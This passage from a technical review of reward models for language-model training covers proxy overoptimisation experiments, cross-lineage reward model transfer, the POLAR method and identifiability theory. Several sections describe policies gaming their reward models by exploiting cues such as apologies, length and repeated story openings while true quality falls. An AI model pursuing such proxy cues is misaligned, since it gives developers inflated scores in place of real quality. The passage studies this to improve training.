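| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method gained 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 on chat. Only the first row averages several runs. In a separate test, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

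It is less clear that the weights caused these gains. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised the result from 59.6% to 67.5%, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

The weights in the language experiments were also almost equal. Raw importance weights can be so uneven that a few pairs dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 5 into 1.0016 and a weight of one million into 1.014. Less flattening did not improve the results. The comparison of components did not include retraining the reward model with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain could come from retraining itself, which may give the new reward model different errors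 from those the policy had learned to exploit.

The method also requires the probability that the original policy assigned to each training response. A developer who collected the pairs from one known model can compute this, but many public datasets mix responses from several models, some of which are unavailable. Weighting also cannot supply judgements of responses that are missing from the data, so if no answer in the data reaches 500 words, it cannot show whether people like answers that long.

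### Judges that reason before answering

The proxies in these experiments output a score directly. A generative reward model can reason before scoring, which might make it harder to fool. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this with creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

The gold reward was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories in which the higher-voted story was marked as better. It labelled new pairs of human-written stories, and these labels were used to train two kinds of smaller judge. Thinking judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while Answer-Only judges gave one directly. Each judge was then kept fixed while it supervised a policy through online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and learns from the judge's choice.

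Thinking judges agreed with the gold labels on human-written stories more often than Answer-Only judges at every size, but policies trained with Answer-Only judges were usually better. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies by Elo, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Under the gold reward, policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak Elo in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. The exception was the smallest policy.

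The policies trained with Thinking judges also declined more, losing an average of 130 Elo points from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. At those averages, the peak version would beat the final one under the gold reward about 68% of the time for policies trained with Thinking judges and 59% for the others. In one run with a Thinking judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

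Some of the average loss may be noise. The ratings sometimes changed a lot in ten steps, and in one run with an untrained judge they rose from 414 to 542. Since the peak is the highest of about 47 measurements, it partly reflects luck, and the final rating will tend to be lower even if the policy has stopped changing. This affects both kinds of judge, but has a larger effect on the less stable runs.

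Raychev and colleagues caution that the results do not identify a mechanism. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned. Answer-Only judges imitated correct verdicts, while Thinking judges learned by reinforcement that rewarded correct verdicts without checking the reasoning. The researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that a Thinking judge could learn arguments that lead to the right verdict on human stories but not on the policy's later stories.

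More training could also make a Thinking judge less useful. One judge trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training, when its accuracy was 82.3%. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy imperfectly predicts the results of optimisation. The judge's accuracy was measured on pairs of human-written stories, while the policy learns from pairs of stories it wrote itself.

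Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The effect of policy size was less consistent with Gao and colleagues' results. With Thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found that their two policies peaked at nearly the same point, but they measured it in KL divergence instead of training steps. A larger policy might reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, although their larger policy did not.

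Weaker regularisation did not cause an earlier decline in this study either. With an Answer-Only judge, the smallest penalty for moving away from the reference policy gave the highest gold rating. A policy can therefore gain from moving further from the reference if its judge is still reliable there, at least as measured by the gold reward.

### When the gold reward is also a model

In the Atari experiment, the true score came from the game, so when it fell, the policy was really failing at the task. In the language experiments, a falling gold reward means that the proxy and the gold model score the responses the policy has learned to write differently. The proxy was trained on the gold model's labels, so it must have relied on something that matched those labels in the training data but stopped matching them later. This is good evidence that the proxy used some cue, but it doesn't identify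 the cue.

Researchers have to look at the responses to find the cue that earns high scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's answers grew by 87 words on average during training, until many reached the length limit. In the second half of training, the proxy score averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged only 0.03. Length is a plausible cue because it increased, but so did other features, such as the number of citations.

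A gold model can also make mistakes on unfamiliar text. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody measured its agreement with people on the stories that the policies wrote late in training. It is an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, like the judges that did best by its scores, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as they do. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the Answer-Only story in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the advantage.

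The opposite error is harder to notice. If the proxy and the gold model reward the same cue, both scores will keep rising while people like the responses less. In one of the settings where an Answer-Only judge did better, 94% of the stories the policy wrote when its gold score peaked began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time is unlikely to penalize that line, especially if both stories begin with it, but a person who reads ten will notice the repetition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

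An average can also hide a specific failure. *CriticHack* (2026), which tests visual reward models for robots, treats a particular mistake becoming more common and a fall in the overall gold measure as two stages of the same process. A robot policy could therefore make one kind of mistake more often before its average result gets worse.

Some evidence comes from human judgements, which avoid the problem of shared tastes between models. McKinney and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model predicted people's choices less well for higher-scoring responses, the kind a policy learns to write. To confirm the declines in the creative writing experiment, people would need to compare stories from each policy's peak with stories from the end of its training, without knowing which were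 which.

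## Reward models used to train a model from another lineage

Gao and colleagues' policies and proxy reward models all came from the GPT-3 family. A developer who downloads a public reward model, perhaps because it tops a benchmark, often wants to train a policy from a different lineage. Malik and colleagues tested how well this works by using many reward models to select among one policy's responses, then using some of them to train the same policy. The reward models that performed best at selection were among the worst for training.

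### Choosing among sixteen responses

The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. It had been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) but not yet trained on preferences. It generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction-following and chat. Each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt, and the researchers graded the picks.

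A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average grade of the responses it picked. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor, and its mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. With stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, more of the 16 responses were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. The 113 reward models also ranged from very poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation is less useful for choosing between two good reward models for a strong policy.

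### Training the same policy with seventeen reward models

The researchers then used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The last column of the table gives its average after PPO, at the best checkpoint across several training settings. The best-of-16 column uses the seven tests above, so the two columns are not on the same scale.

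| Row | Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu RL | Skywork and Tulu | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
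| 7 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
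| 15 | Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Tulu RL is a later checkpoint in the same series as the policy, so the first nine reward models share the policy's lineage. They were also trained on preference data whose prompts match those used in PPO. The policies trained with these nine scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although the reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. A version of Tulu trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

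Accuracy still matters among the least accurate reward models. The reward model in row 11 scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing and left the policy's performance where it started. The one in row 12 consistently preferred wrong answers and lowered the policy's average by 16 points.

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct raised the policy's score by 0.4, 1.7 and 2.3 points, compared with about six points for reward models from the policy's own lineage. The Llama-based models had the three highest benchmark scores and the three best results in best-of-16. A reward model trained on flipped labels, with a benchmark score of 42.0, trained the policy at least as well as any of them.

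Some rows differ only in the base model. Rows 2, 13 and 14 used the same data, learning rate and number of passes, but the policy reached 60.4 with the Tulu base and only 54.5 and 55.8 with the Llama base. With Tulu data alone, it reached 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tulu base and 56.4 with the Llama base. These gaps of three to six points are larger than the differences between policies whose reward models had identical listed settings, which were 0.8 points in one case and 1.3 in another. The gaps persisted when Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a smaller KL penalty.

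### Good judges that train badly

The Llama-based reward models passed the usual test of transfer to another policy but were not useful in training. The best-of-16 responses came from the same policy that PPO then trained, so these reward models were better than the others at judging that policy's text. Unfamiliarity with its style cannot explain their failure, because the Tulu preference data include responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself. The case therefore differs from that of Anthropic's early reward model, which misjudged handwritten answers.

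Best-of-16 depends only on which response scores highest, whereas PPO also depends on the sizes of the score gaps and continues as the policy changes. A reward model could therefore work for best-of-16 but fail in PPO, either because it judges later responses badly or because its scores differ too little among the responses the policy is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models tend to train a policy badly when they are accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own. The best-of-16 results make such inaccuracy an unlikely explanation here, at least at the start of training.

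Malik and colleagues found another possible cause when they scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank text from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. This bias was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. PPO learns from differences in score, so an equal bonus for all of a policy's responses would not affect it. But if responses score higher the closer they are to Llama's phrasing, the policy can raise its score by imitating Llama's style without giving better answers. Comparing the trained policies' text with Llama's would show whether this happened.

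The training procedure could also be responsible. PPO uses a value network to estimate how well an unfinished response will score, and developers often start this network from the reward model's weights. If they did so here, changing the reward model's base also changed the value network's starting weights.

### What one policy can show about lineage

Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training, so they are more closely related than the term "different lineages" suggests. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because combining different tokenizers is complicated. The experiment therefore included no reward models based on Qwen or Gemma. This small difference in ancestry had a surprisingly large effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether a more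 distant ancestor would be worse.

There was only one starting policy, so every reward model built on Llama Instruct was also mismatched with the policy. These reward models may instead be poorly suited to training any policy. Training Llama Instruct with both kinds of reward model would test this. If the lineage mismatch is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should give better results in that test.

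The reward models in rows 16 and 17 have a different mismatch: they have the right base but learned only from Skywork's preference data. Malik and colleagues attribute these models' weaker results to the prompts in that data, which differ from those used in PPO. But the Skywork collection is also much smaller, with 80,000 pairs against 270,000, and its pairs come from other datasets and other judges. The evidence is also weaker here, because with the same training settings, the Skywork reward model in row 17 brought the policy to 58.5, only one to two points below the Tulu ones in rows 4 and 7. Both Skywork-only models also did relatively badly in best-of-16, so they may be worse at scoring this policy's responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model in row 9 did even worse in best-of-16 but trained the policy to 60.2.

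No reward model in the experiment combines a Llama base with Skywork data alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects of the two mismatches add up. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This advice is sensible for PPO, but the evidence for it comes mainly from three reward models.

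### Four policies and reward models from several families

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four policies by PPO with the same set of reward models. They did this to evaluate their own reward model, POLAR, but the design also allows a better test of lineage. The table shows each policy's average over 20 tests.

| Policy | Before PPO | Skywork 8B (Llama) | Skywork 27B (Gemma) | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 20B | POLAR 7B |
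|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 70.5 |

The Skywork 8B reward model comes from the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct checkpoint as the Llama policy. It raised that policy's score by 1.9 points, while the Gemma-based Skywork model, trained on the same preference data, raised it by 2.1. The Gemma-based model raised the other three policies' scores by 0.4 to 0.8 points more than the Llama-based model did. Sharing a checkpoint with the policy therefore seems to have added a few tenths of a point at most, far less than in the Tulu experiment.

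The InternLM2 reward models fit the lineage account better. They raised InternLM3, a later model from the same developer, by 1.3 and 1.6 points, but raised the other three policies by an average of 0.2 and 0.8. Both Skywork models raised InternLM3 slightly less than they raised the other policies, so InternLM3 wasn't simply easier to improve.

Dou and colleagues averaged their results over several random seeds, but their experiment was not designed to isolate lineage, and the reward models also differ in size and training data. The policies had already been through preference training, so an ordinary reward model had less room to improve them than it had with Tulu 3 8B SFT. Because the gains are only around two points, a matching reward model could hardly show a six-point advantage.

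Other recent experiments leave the question open. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained a small Qwen policy by PPO on several groups' reward models, including one built on Llama. This shows that such training is technically possible, but they measured success by the reward itself, which can rise while quality falls. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reported a 6.7-point gain in win rate on website programming with a reward model and a policy built from the same Qwen checkpoint, but they did not compare this with a reward model of another lineage.

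### When an inaccurate reward model trains better

The flat results in the first nine rows of the Tulu table are also puzzling, since accuracy seems to have stopped mattering. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a partial explanation. They analysed a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of responses. In the simplest case, where the responses share no features, training raises the log-odds of a response y at a rate of

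π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the response's current probability. A response must beat the average to become more likely, and it rises faster if it is already common.

Suppose a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.30, while the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01. All other answers have a reward of zero, so the average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's probability then rises at a rate of 0.102 and the best answer's at 0.008, so the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer. A reward model that mistakenly gave the mediocre answer zero would prevent this, so its error would help. If the mediocre answer instead started at a probability of 0.05 and the best at 0.10, the best answer's probability would rise almost five times as fast as the mediocre one's, and the same error would make little difference.

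The value of a reward model therefore depends on the initial policy, even if the standard of quality is fixed. Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that weight ranking errors by how much they harm training. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy for Llama, OLMo and Qwen policies, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Under the theory, a reward model that scores 50 on a benchmark can be as useful as one that scores 69. The theory doesn't explain why reward models built on Llama Instruct would make the more harmful errors.

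### Rewarding closeness to a reference

POLAR (policy discriminative learning) scores a candidate response by comparing it with a reference response to the same prompt, rather than judging it in isolation. The score is higher the more the candidate seems to come from the policy that produced the reference. Dou and colleagues start from the relation behind DPO's implicit reward, in which every reward corresponds to a target policy. They reason that learning to tell policies apart therefore prepares a network to score responses by any standard of quality.

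For each training example, one language model writes two continuations of a text, A₁ and A₂, and another writes B. The network minimises

log(1 + exp(r(x, A₁, B) − r(x, A₁, A₂)))

The reward model was first trained with the usual preference loss, but the preferred response was the one generated by the same model or checkpoint as a reference response. The responses came from a pool of 184 models and checkpoints, and this stage needed no human judgements. People then ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second above the third.

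POLAR's seven-billion-parameter version raised the four policies by 6.0 to 9.0 points, while the largest gain from any ordinary reward model was 4.0. Dou and colleagues also tested which parts of the method produced the improvement, using InternLM3 as the policy. An ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings raised the policy by 3.2 points. Adding references brought the gain to 4.3, and adding the authorship training brought it to 6.7. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference responses produced no gain, so POLAR's improvement did not come just from supplying good answers to copy.

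Some of the improvement may be stylistic. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models wrote the references for PPO and also supplied many of the responses that people ranked. The Llama policy gained 21.4 points on general chat tests, which language models usually judge, but 4.6 in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. The gains in mathematics and programming are better evidence of quality because those answers are right or wrong regardless of style.

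### Transfer without a policy-independent score

POLAR worked on policies from three families, but its training data included outputs from all three: the Llama policy, both Qwen policies, and many checkpoints of InternLM3's base model. The PPO results therefore do not test whether POLAR can train a policy from a lineage absent from that data.

These results do show that a reward model can help several policies without measuring a quality of the response alone. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how often the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a correct one-sentence answer. A candidate identical to the reference scores 0.69, and a reworded correct sentence scores −1.34. A correct answer that first spells out the word scores −6.48. One that spells out the word and miscounts, but still gives the correct final answer, scores −9.29. All the fully correct answers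 score higher than the faulty ones, but two correct answers can differ more in score than a correct answer and a faulty one. A different reference would presumably change these scores without making the candidates any better or worse.

With authorship training alone, the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model predicted human preferences with 66.3% accuracy, about the same as a general measure of text similarity (65.5%). The reference in this test was the response people had ranked highest, so similarity to it was already a useful cue. Further training on human rankings raised accuracy to 74.0%, compared with 72.4% for the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. The larger POLAR model was about as accurate as the smaller one, but the Llama policy trained with it scored 56.3 instead of 52.7, so accuracy again did not reflect a large difference in training results.

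Dou and colleagues also report preliminary signs that POLAR can favour correct answers when the reference is an answer to a different question that requires similar reasoning. If the result holds, the network compares more than wording, because the reference doesn't contain the correct answer. They have not yet tested this systematically.

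## What preference judgements cannot determine about a reward

POLAR helped several policies even though its scores depended on a reference answer. According to an older theory, a learned reward function should transfer further, to any agent with the same goal. The theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers the reward an agent is pursuing from how it acts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed the problem in 1998. He and Andrew Ng later called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line when discussing self-driving cars. How someone steers and brakes on a dry road is a poor guide to driving on ice, but the goal of arriving quickly and safely stays the same.

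The argument concerns the true reward function, and a learned one has the same advantage only if the data determine it. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates how to bake a cake in a particular kitchen. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen are interchangeable for a robot that will work there. A different kitchen may offer options that the expert never had, and the two functions may then favour different ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions remain possible after an algorithm has seen unlimited data of a given kind.

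### Scores for different prompts

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If we add any function of the prompt, c(x), to every score, it cancels in the difference, so no number of these comparisons can reveal c. For example, a reward model could give the best answer to one question a 2 and the worst answer to another a 5. Adding 3 to every score for the first question and subtracting 3 from every score for the second would reverse those two scores without changing the training loss.

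Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt does not affect best-of-n, which compares responses to a single prompt. It also leaves the ideal policy under a KL penalty unchanged, because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The term matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to discard every answer below a cut-off. A question and its translation are different prompts, so c can also differ between languages. The preference loss does not correct such a difference. This may have allowed the shifts that Zhou and colleagues found, but it does not explain why languages with less text tend to get higher scores.

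Skalse and colleagues considered raters who compare complete courses of action from every possible starting point. Their comparisons leave only one constant undetermined in the total rewards. Language-model data leave one undetermined for each prompt, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another, but raters may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a proof. Absolute ratings also solve the problem. In the six-language summary experiment, each score corresponded to a definite probability of a yes, so no constant was left undetermined.

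Raters who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about a reward than raters who never do, because how often they err depends on the gap in reward between two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If they prefer A 95% of the time, the gap is about 3. Raters who never erred would reveal only the order of the answers, which is not always enough to compare policies. Suppose that bad, mediocre and good answers are worth 0, 1 and 10, and a reward model scores them 0, 9 and 10. A policy that always gives the mediocre answer is worth 1, and one that gives good and bad answers equally often is worth 5. The reward model orders the answers correctly but prefers the worse policy, giving the first an average score of 9 and the second 5.

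Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage of noisy judgements depends on the exact formula for mistakes and on seeing each pair many times. Preference datasets usually contain only a few judgements per pair, so a network has to estimate the size of a gap from pairs it represents as similar.

### Responses outside the data

The training loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so changing the score of any response outside those pairs, by any amount, does not affect the loss. A dataset of 100,000 pairs contains at most 200,000 responses, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens.

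How a reward model scores new responses therefore depends on its inductive bias, the tendencies that lead a learning algorithm to one solution when the data permit many. Skalse and colleagues draw the same conclusion about a reward learned in one environment and used in another where the agent can reach very different situations. In principle, unlimited samples from a language model would include every possible response, because the model gives each one some probability, and only the constants would remain undetermined. Real datasets are finite, so they leave more undetermined than the theory of unlimited data suggests.

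A reward model's inductive bias comes from its pretraining, its architecture and how it computes the score. Razin and colleagues' agreement experiment shows how much this bias can matter, since explicit and implicit reward models fitted the same pairs perfectly but ranked nearly all the reworded pairs differently. The relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues reported may be another example.

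A reward model needs some inductive bias to score new responses, so the bias is not a defect in itself. The preference data do not guarantee that an English reward model will improve Turkish summaries. When it does, much of the improvement is due to pretraining, which led the network to represent the two languages similarly.

### When the environment changes

Skalse and colleagues also proved a theorem about transfer that sounds more damaging. In their setting, an agent takes an action in one state and arrives in a next state. The probabilities of arriving in each next state are called the dynamics of the environment. The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Many methods infer rewards from the actions an agent prefers, and these preferences depend only on an action's average reward over the possible next states. The rewards for individual next states can therefore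 change without affecting the data, as long as the average stays the same.

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and both states have a true reward of 1. Any learned rewards a and b fit the data if (a + b)/2 = 1. The environment then changes so that the action leads to A 90% of the time. Rewards of −125.25 for A and 127.25 for B still fit the old data, but their average in the new environment is −100, when the correct value is 1. We could get any other average by choosing a and b differently, because two different sets of probabilities give two equations that some pair of rewards always satisfies. By the theorem, the old data do not constrain the learned value of any action whose consequences have changed.

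The example in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third. The other directions work the same way. These illustrative rewards produce the effect that they describe:

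| Actual move | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, both functions give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. An algorithm that learns from the robot's choices there cannot distinguish the two functions. On a grid without slipping, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

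Skalse and Abate prove that two such functions can be as far apart as their measure of distance allows, however slightly the dynamics change. But smaller changes require more extreme rewards. If the probability of reaching A in the earlier example rises only from 50 to 51%, and all rewards must lie between −2 and 2, the new average stays between 0.98 and 1.02. A limit on the size of rewards, which the theorem does not assume, would therefore give some protection against small changes.

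The theorem matters little for a reward model that scores single responses. Here the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. These dynamics are the same for every policy and language. They are also deterministic, so there are no alternative next states among which reward could be redistributed.

Preference data also avoid the problem because raters compare what actually happened. On the slippery grid, they could distinguish the two reward functions by saying whether a diagonal move is better than a straight one. In Skalse and colleagues' catalogue, comparisons of observed courses of action lack the ambiguity the theorem depends on.

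Conversations and agents that run programs are less clear cases, because the user's reply or the program's output becomes part of the next state. Suppose raters see only a model's message and prefer messages that end with a clarifying question, since most people would answer. Their judgement averages over the replies they imagine. In an automated system where nobody answers, the reward model would score such a message too highly. Neither paper discusses this case, so applying the theorem to conversations is an interpretation.

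Comparisons of complete courses of action also don't determine how the total reward is divided among the steps. Skalse and Abate show that this division matters when the discount factor changes. The discount factor is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. Suppose we add 90 to the reward for the first step of a detour and subtract 100 from the reward for the second. The changes cancel if the discount factor is 0.9, but the detour gains 10 points if it is 0.8. Developers who give a language model one score for the whole response avoid this problem, but it could arise if they derived rewards for individual steps from comparisons of whole responses.

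### The least information that predicts a judgement

A summary of some data is sufficient for a judgement if it predicts the judgement as well as the complete data do. A minimal sufficient statistic is a sufficient summary that we can calculate from any other sufficient summary, so it contains only the information needed to predict the judgement that well. For Bradley-Terry judgements, it is the reward behind the raters' choices, a single number for each response, up to a constant added to the rewards of all responses to the same prompt.

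Which summaries are sufficient depends on the responses in the data. Suppose these include only long correct answers and short incorrect ones. Correctness and length each predict the judgements as well as the complete answers do. We can also calculate each from the other, so both are minimal sufficient statistics. Length is then the extreme form of the correlated cue, with a correlation of 1. Adding short correct answers makes length insufficient, even though the raters' standard has not changed.

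A few pairs in which the longer answer is the wrong one may not be enough in practice to teach a network to measure correctness instead of length. Suppose that raters report the true order of a pair 79% of the time, and that ranking by length gives the wrong order in only 1% of pairs. A network that measures correctness will match 79% of the labels, and one that measures length will match 78.4%. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the two networks rank only 100 pairs differently, and the raters' labels match the length ranking in about 21 of those. If length is much easier to learn, training could easily produce a network that measures length.

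A network that must also predict text cannot rely on correctness or length alone, because a short correct proof and a long faulty one are likely to continue differently. Reward models start from such networks, which helps to explain why their hidden states contain far more than the preference judgement requires. Preference training does not require the network to keep this extra information, and Hong and colleagues suspected that their non-English reward models had lost some of it. Even if the network keeps both features, the scoring layer could use either one, because either is enough to judge the training pairs.

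### Natural latents and agreement across translations

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, have proposed stricter conditions for a summary, which do not refer to any judgement. They call a summary that meets these conditions a natural latent. It describes what several observations have in common, and it must satisfy two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, the observations are independent of one another, so it includes everything they share.
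- Redundancy: we can recover the latent from any one of the observations. A weaker version requires only that we can still recover it after leaving any one out.

The bias of a coin is a simple example, where the observations are two long series of tosses. We can approximate the bias well from either series. Once we know the bias, the first series doesn't help us predict the second.

A summary that satisfies mediation determines any summary that satisfies redundancy. Let M satisfy mediation for two observations, and let R satisfy redundancy, so that we can calculate R from either observation alone. Once we know M, the observations are independent, and so are the two calculations of R. But both calculations always give the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so R must be constant once we know M. If two people each find a summary that satisfies both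 conditions, each can therefore calculate theirs from the other's, even if they were interested in different tasks. The conditions still refer to a particular distribution of observations, so some dependence on data remains.

We can treat a response and its translation as two observations of the same content. If a reward model gives the German and Turkish versions of a summary the same score, we can calculate that score from either version, which resembles redundancy. This is an interpretation that the cross-language experiments were not designed to test.

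On this reading, agreement across translations is weak evidence that the score measures abstract quality, because any cue that survives translation also satisfies redundancy. The score does not satisfy mediation, because two versions of a summary share names, facts and a topic that no single score contains. Mediation would require something close to the full content. By the argument above, the full content determines every redundant quantity, including both correctness and the amount of detail, so neither condition separates quality from cues that survive translation.

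A better test would use observations that have little in common except correctness. For a mathematics problem, these might be a terse solution, a chatty one and a working program. If we could recover the same score from any of the three, length or format could not easily explain it.

### Narrowing the possibilities with varied data

A single source of judgements leaves many reward functions possible, but a second source can rule some of them out. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither of two data sources contains all the information in the other, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. This is because each source is affected by some changes to the reward function that don't affect the other, and the combined data can reveal a change that affects either source.

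Suppose the true reward is the quality q, and a reward model scores responses by w × q + v × c, where c is a cue. In the first dataset c always equals q, so any weights with w + v = 1 fit perfectly. In a second dataset the cue is reversed, so that c = −q, and a perfect fit requires w − v = 1. The only solution to both equations is w = 1 and v = 0, so only a reward model that ignores the cue fits both datasets perfectly.

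The second dataset doesn't have to reverse the cue. If c is half of q, then w + v/2 must equal 1, which gives the same solution, though less reliably if the labels are noisy. But a translated copy of the first dataset, in which c still equals q, only repeats the first equation. Judgements in six languages can therefore leave w and v as undetermined as judgements in one, unless the relation between cue and quality differs between languages. The example is also simpler than practice because it has only one cue, while a large network could use thousands.

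Combining sources of evidence about a reward assumes that they reflect the same standard. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. If an algorithm treats both her words and her choices as reliable, every reward function fits badly, and the usual rule for combining probabilities gives meaningless results. They propose considering a wider range of reward functions when sources conflict, but tested this only in a toy environment.

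To measure how well a set of responses represents those that matter, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use a quantity called the coverage coefficient. If π is the policy that wrote the training responses and π* the policy the developer hopes to reach, it is

C = average of π*(y|x) / π(y|x), over prompts and over responses y written by π*

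C is 1 if the two policies are identical, and very large if π* often produces responses that π almost never produces. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for one method of learning from a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to C/√n. The same guarantee therefore requires C² times as many comparisons as when C is 1.

For illustration, suppose there are only two kinds of response, and π* writes each half of the time:

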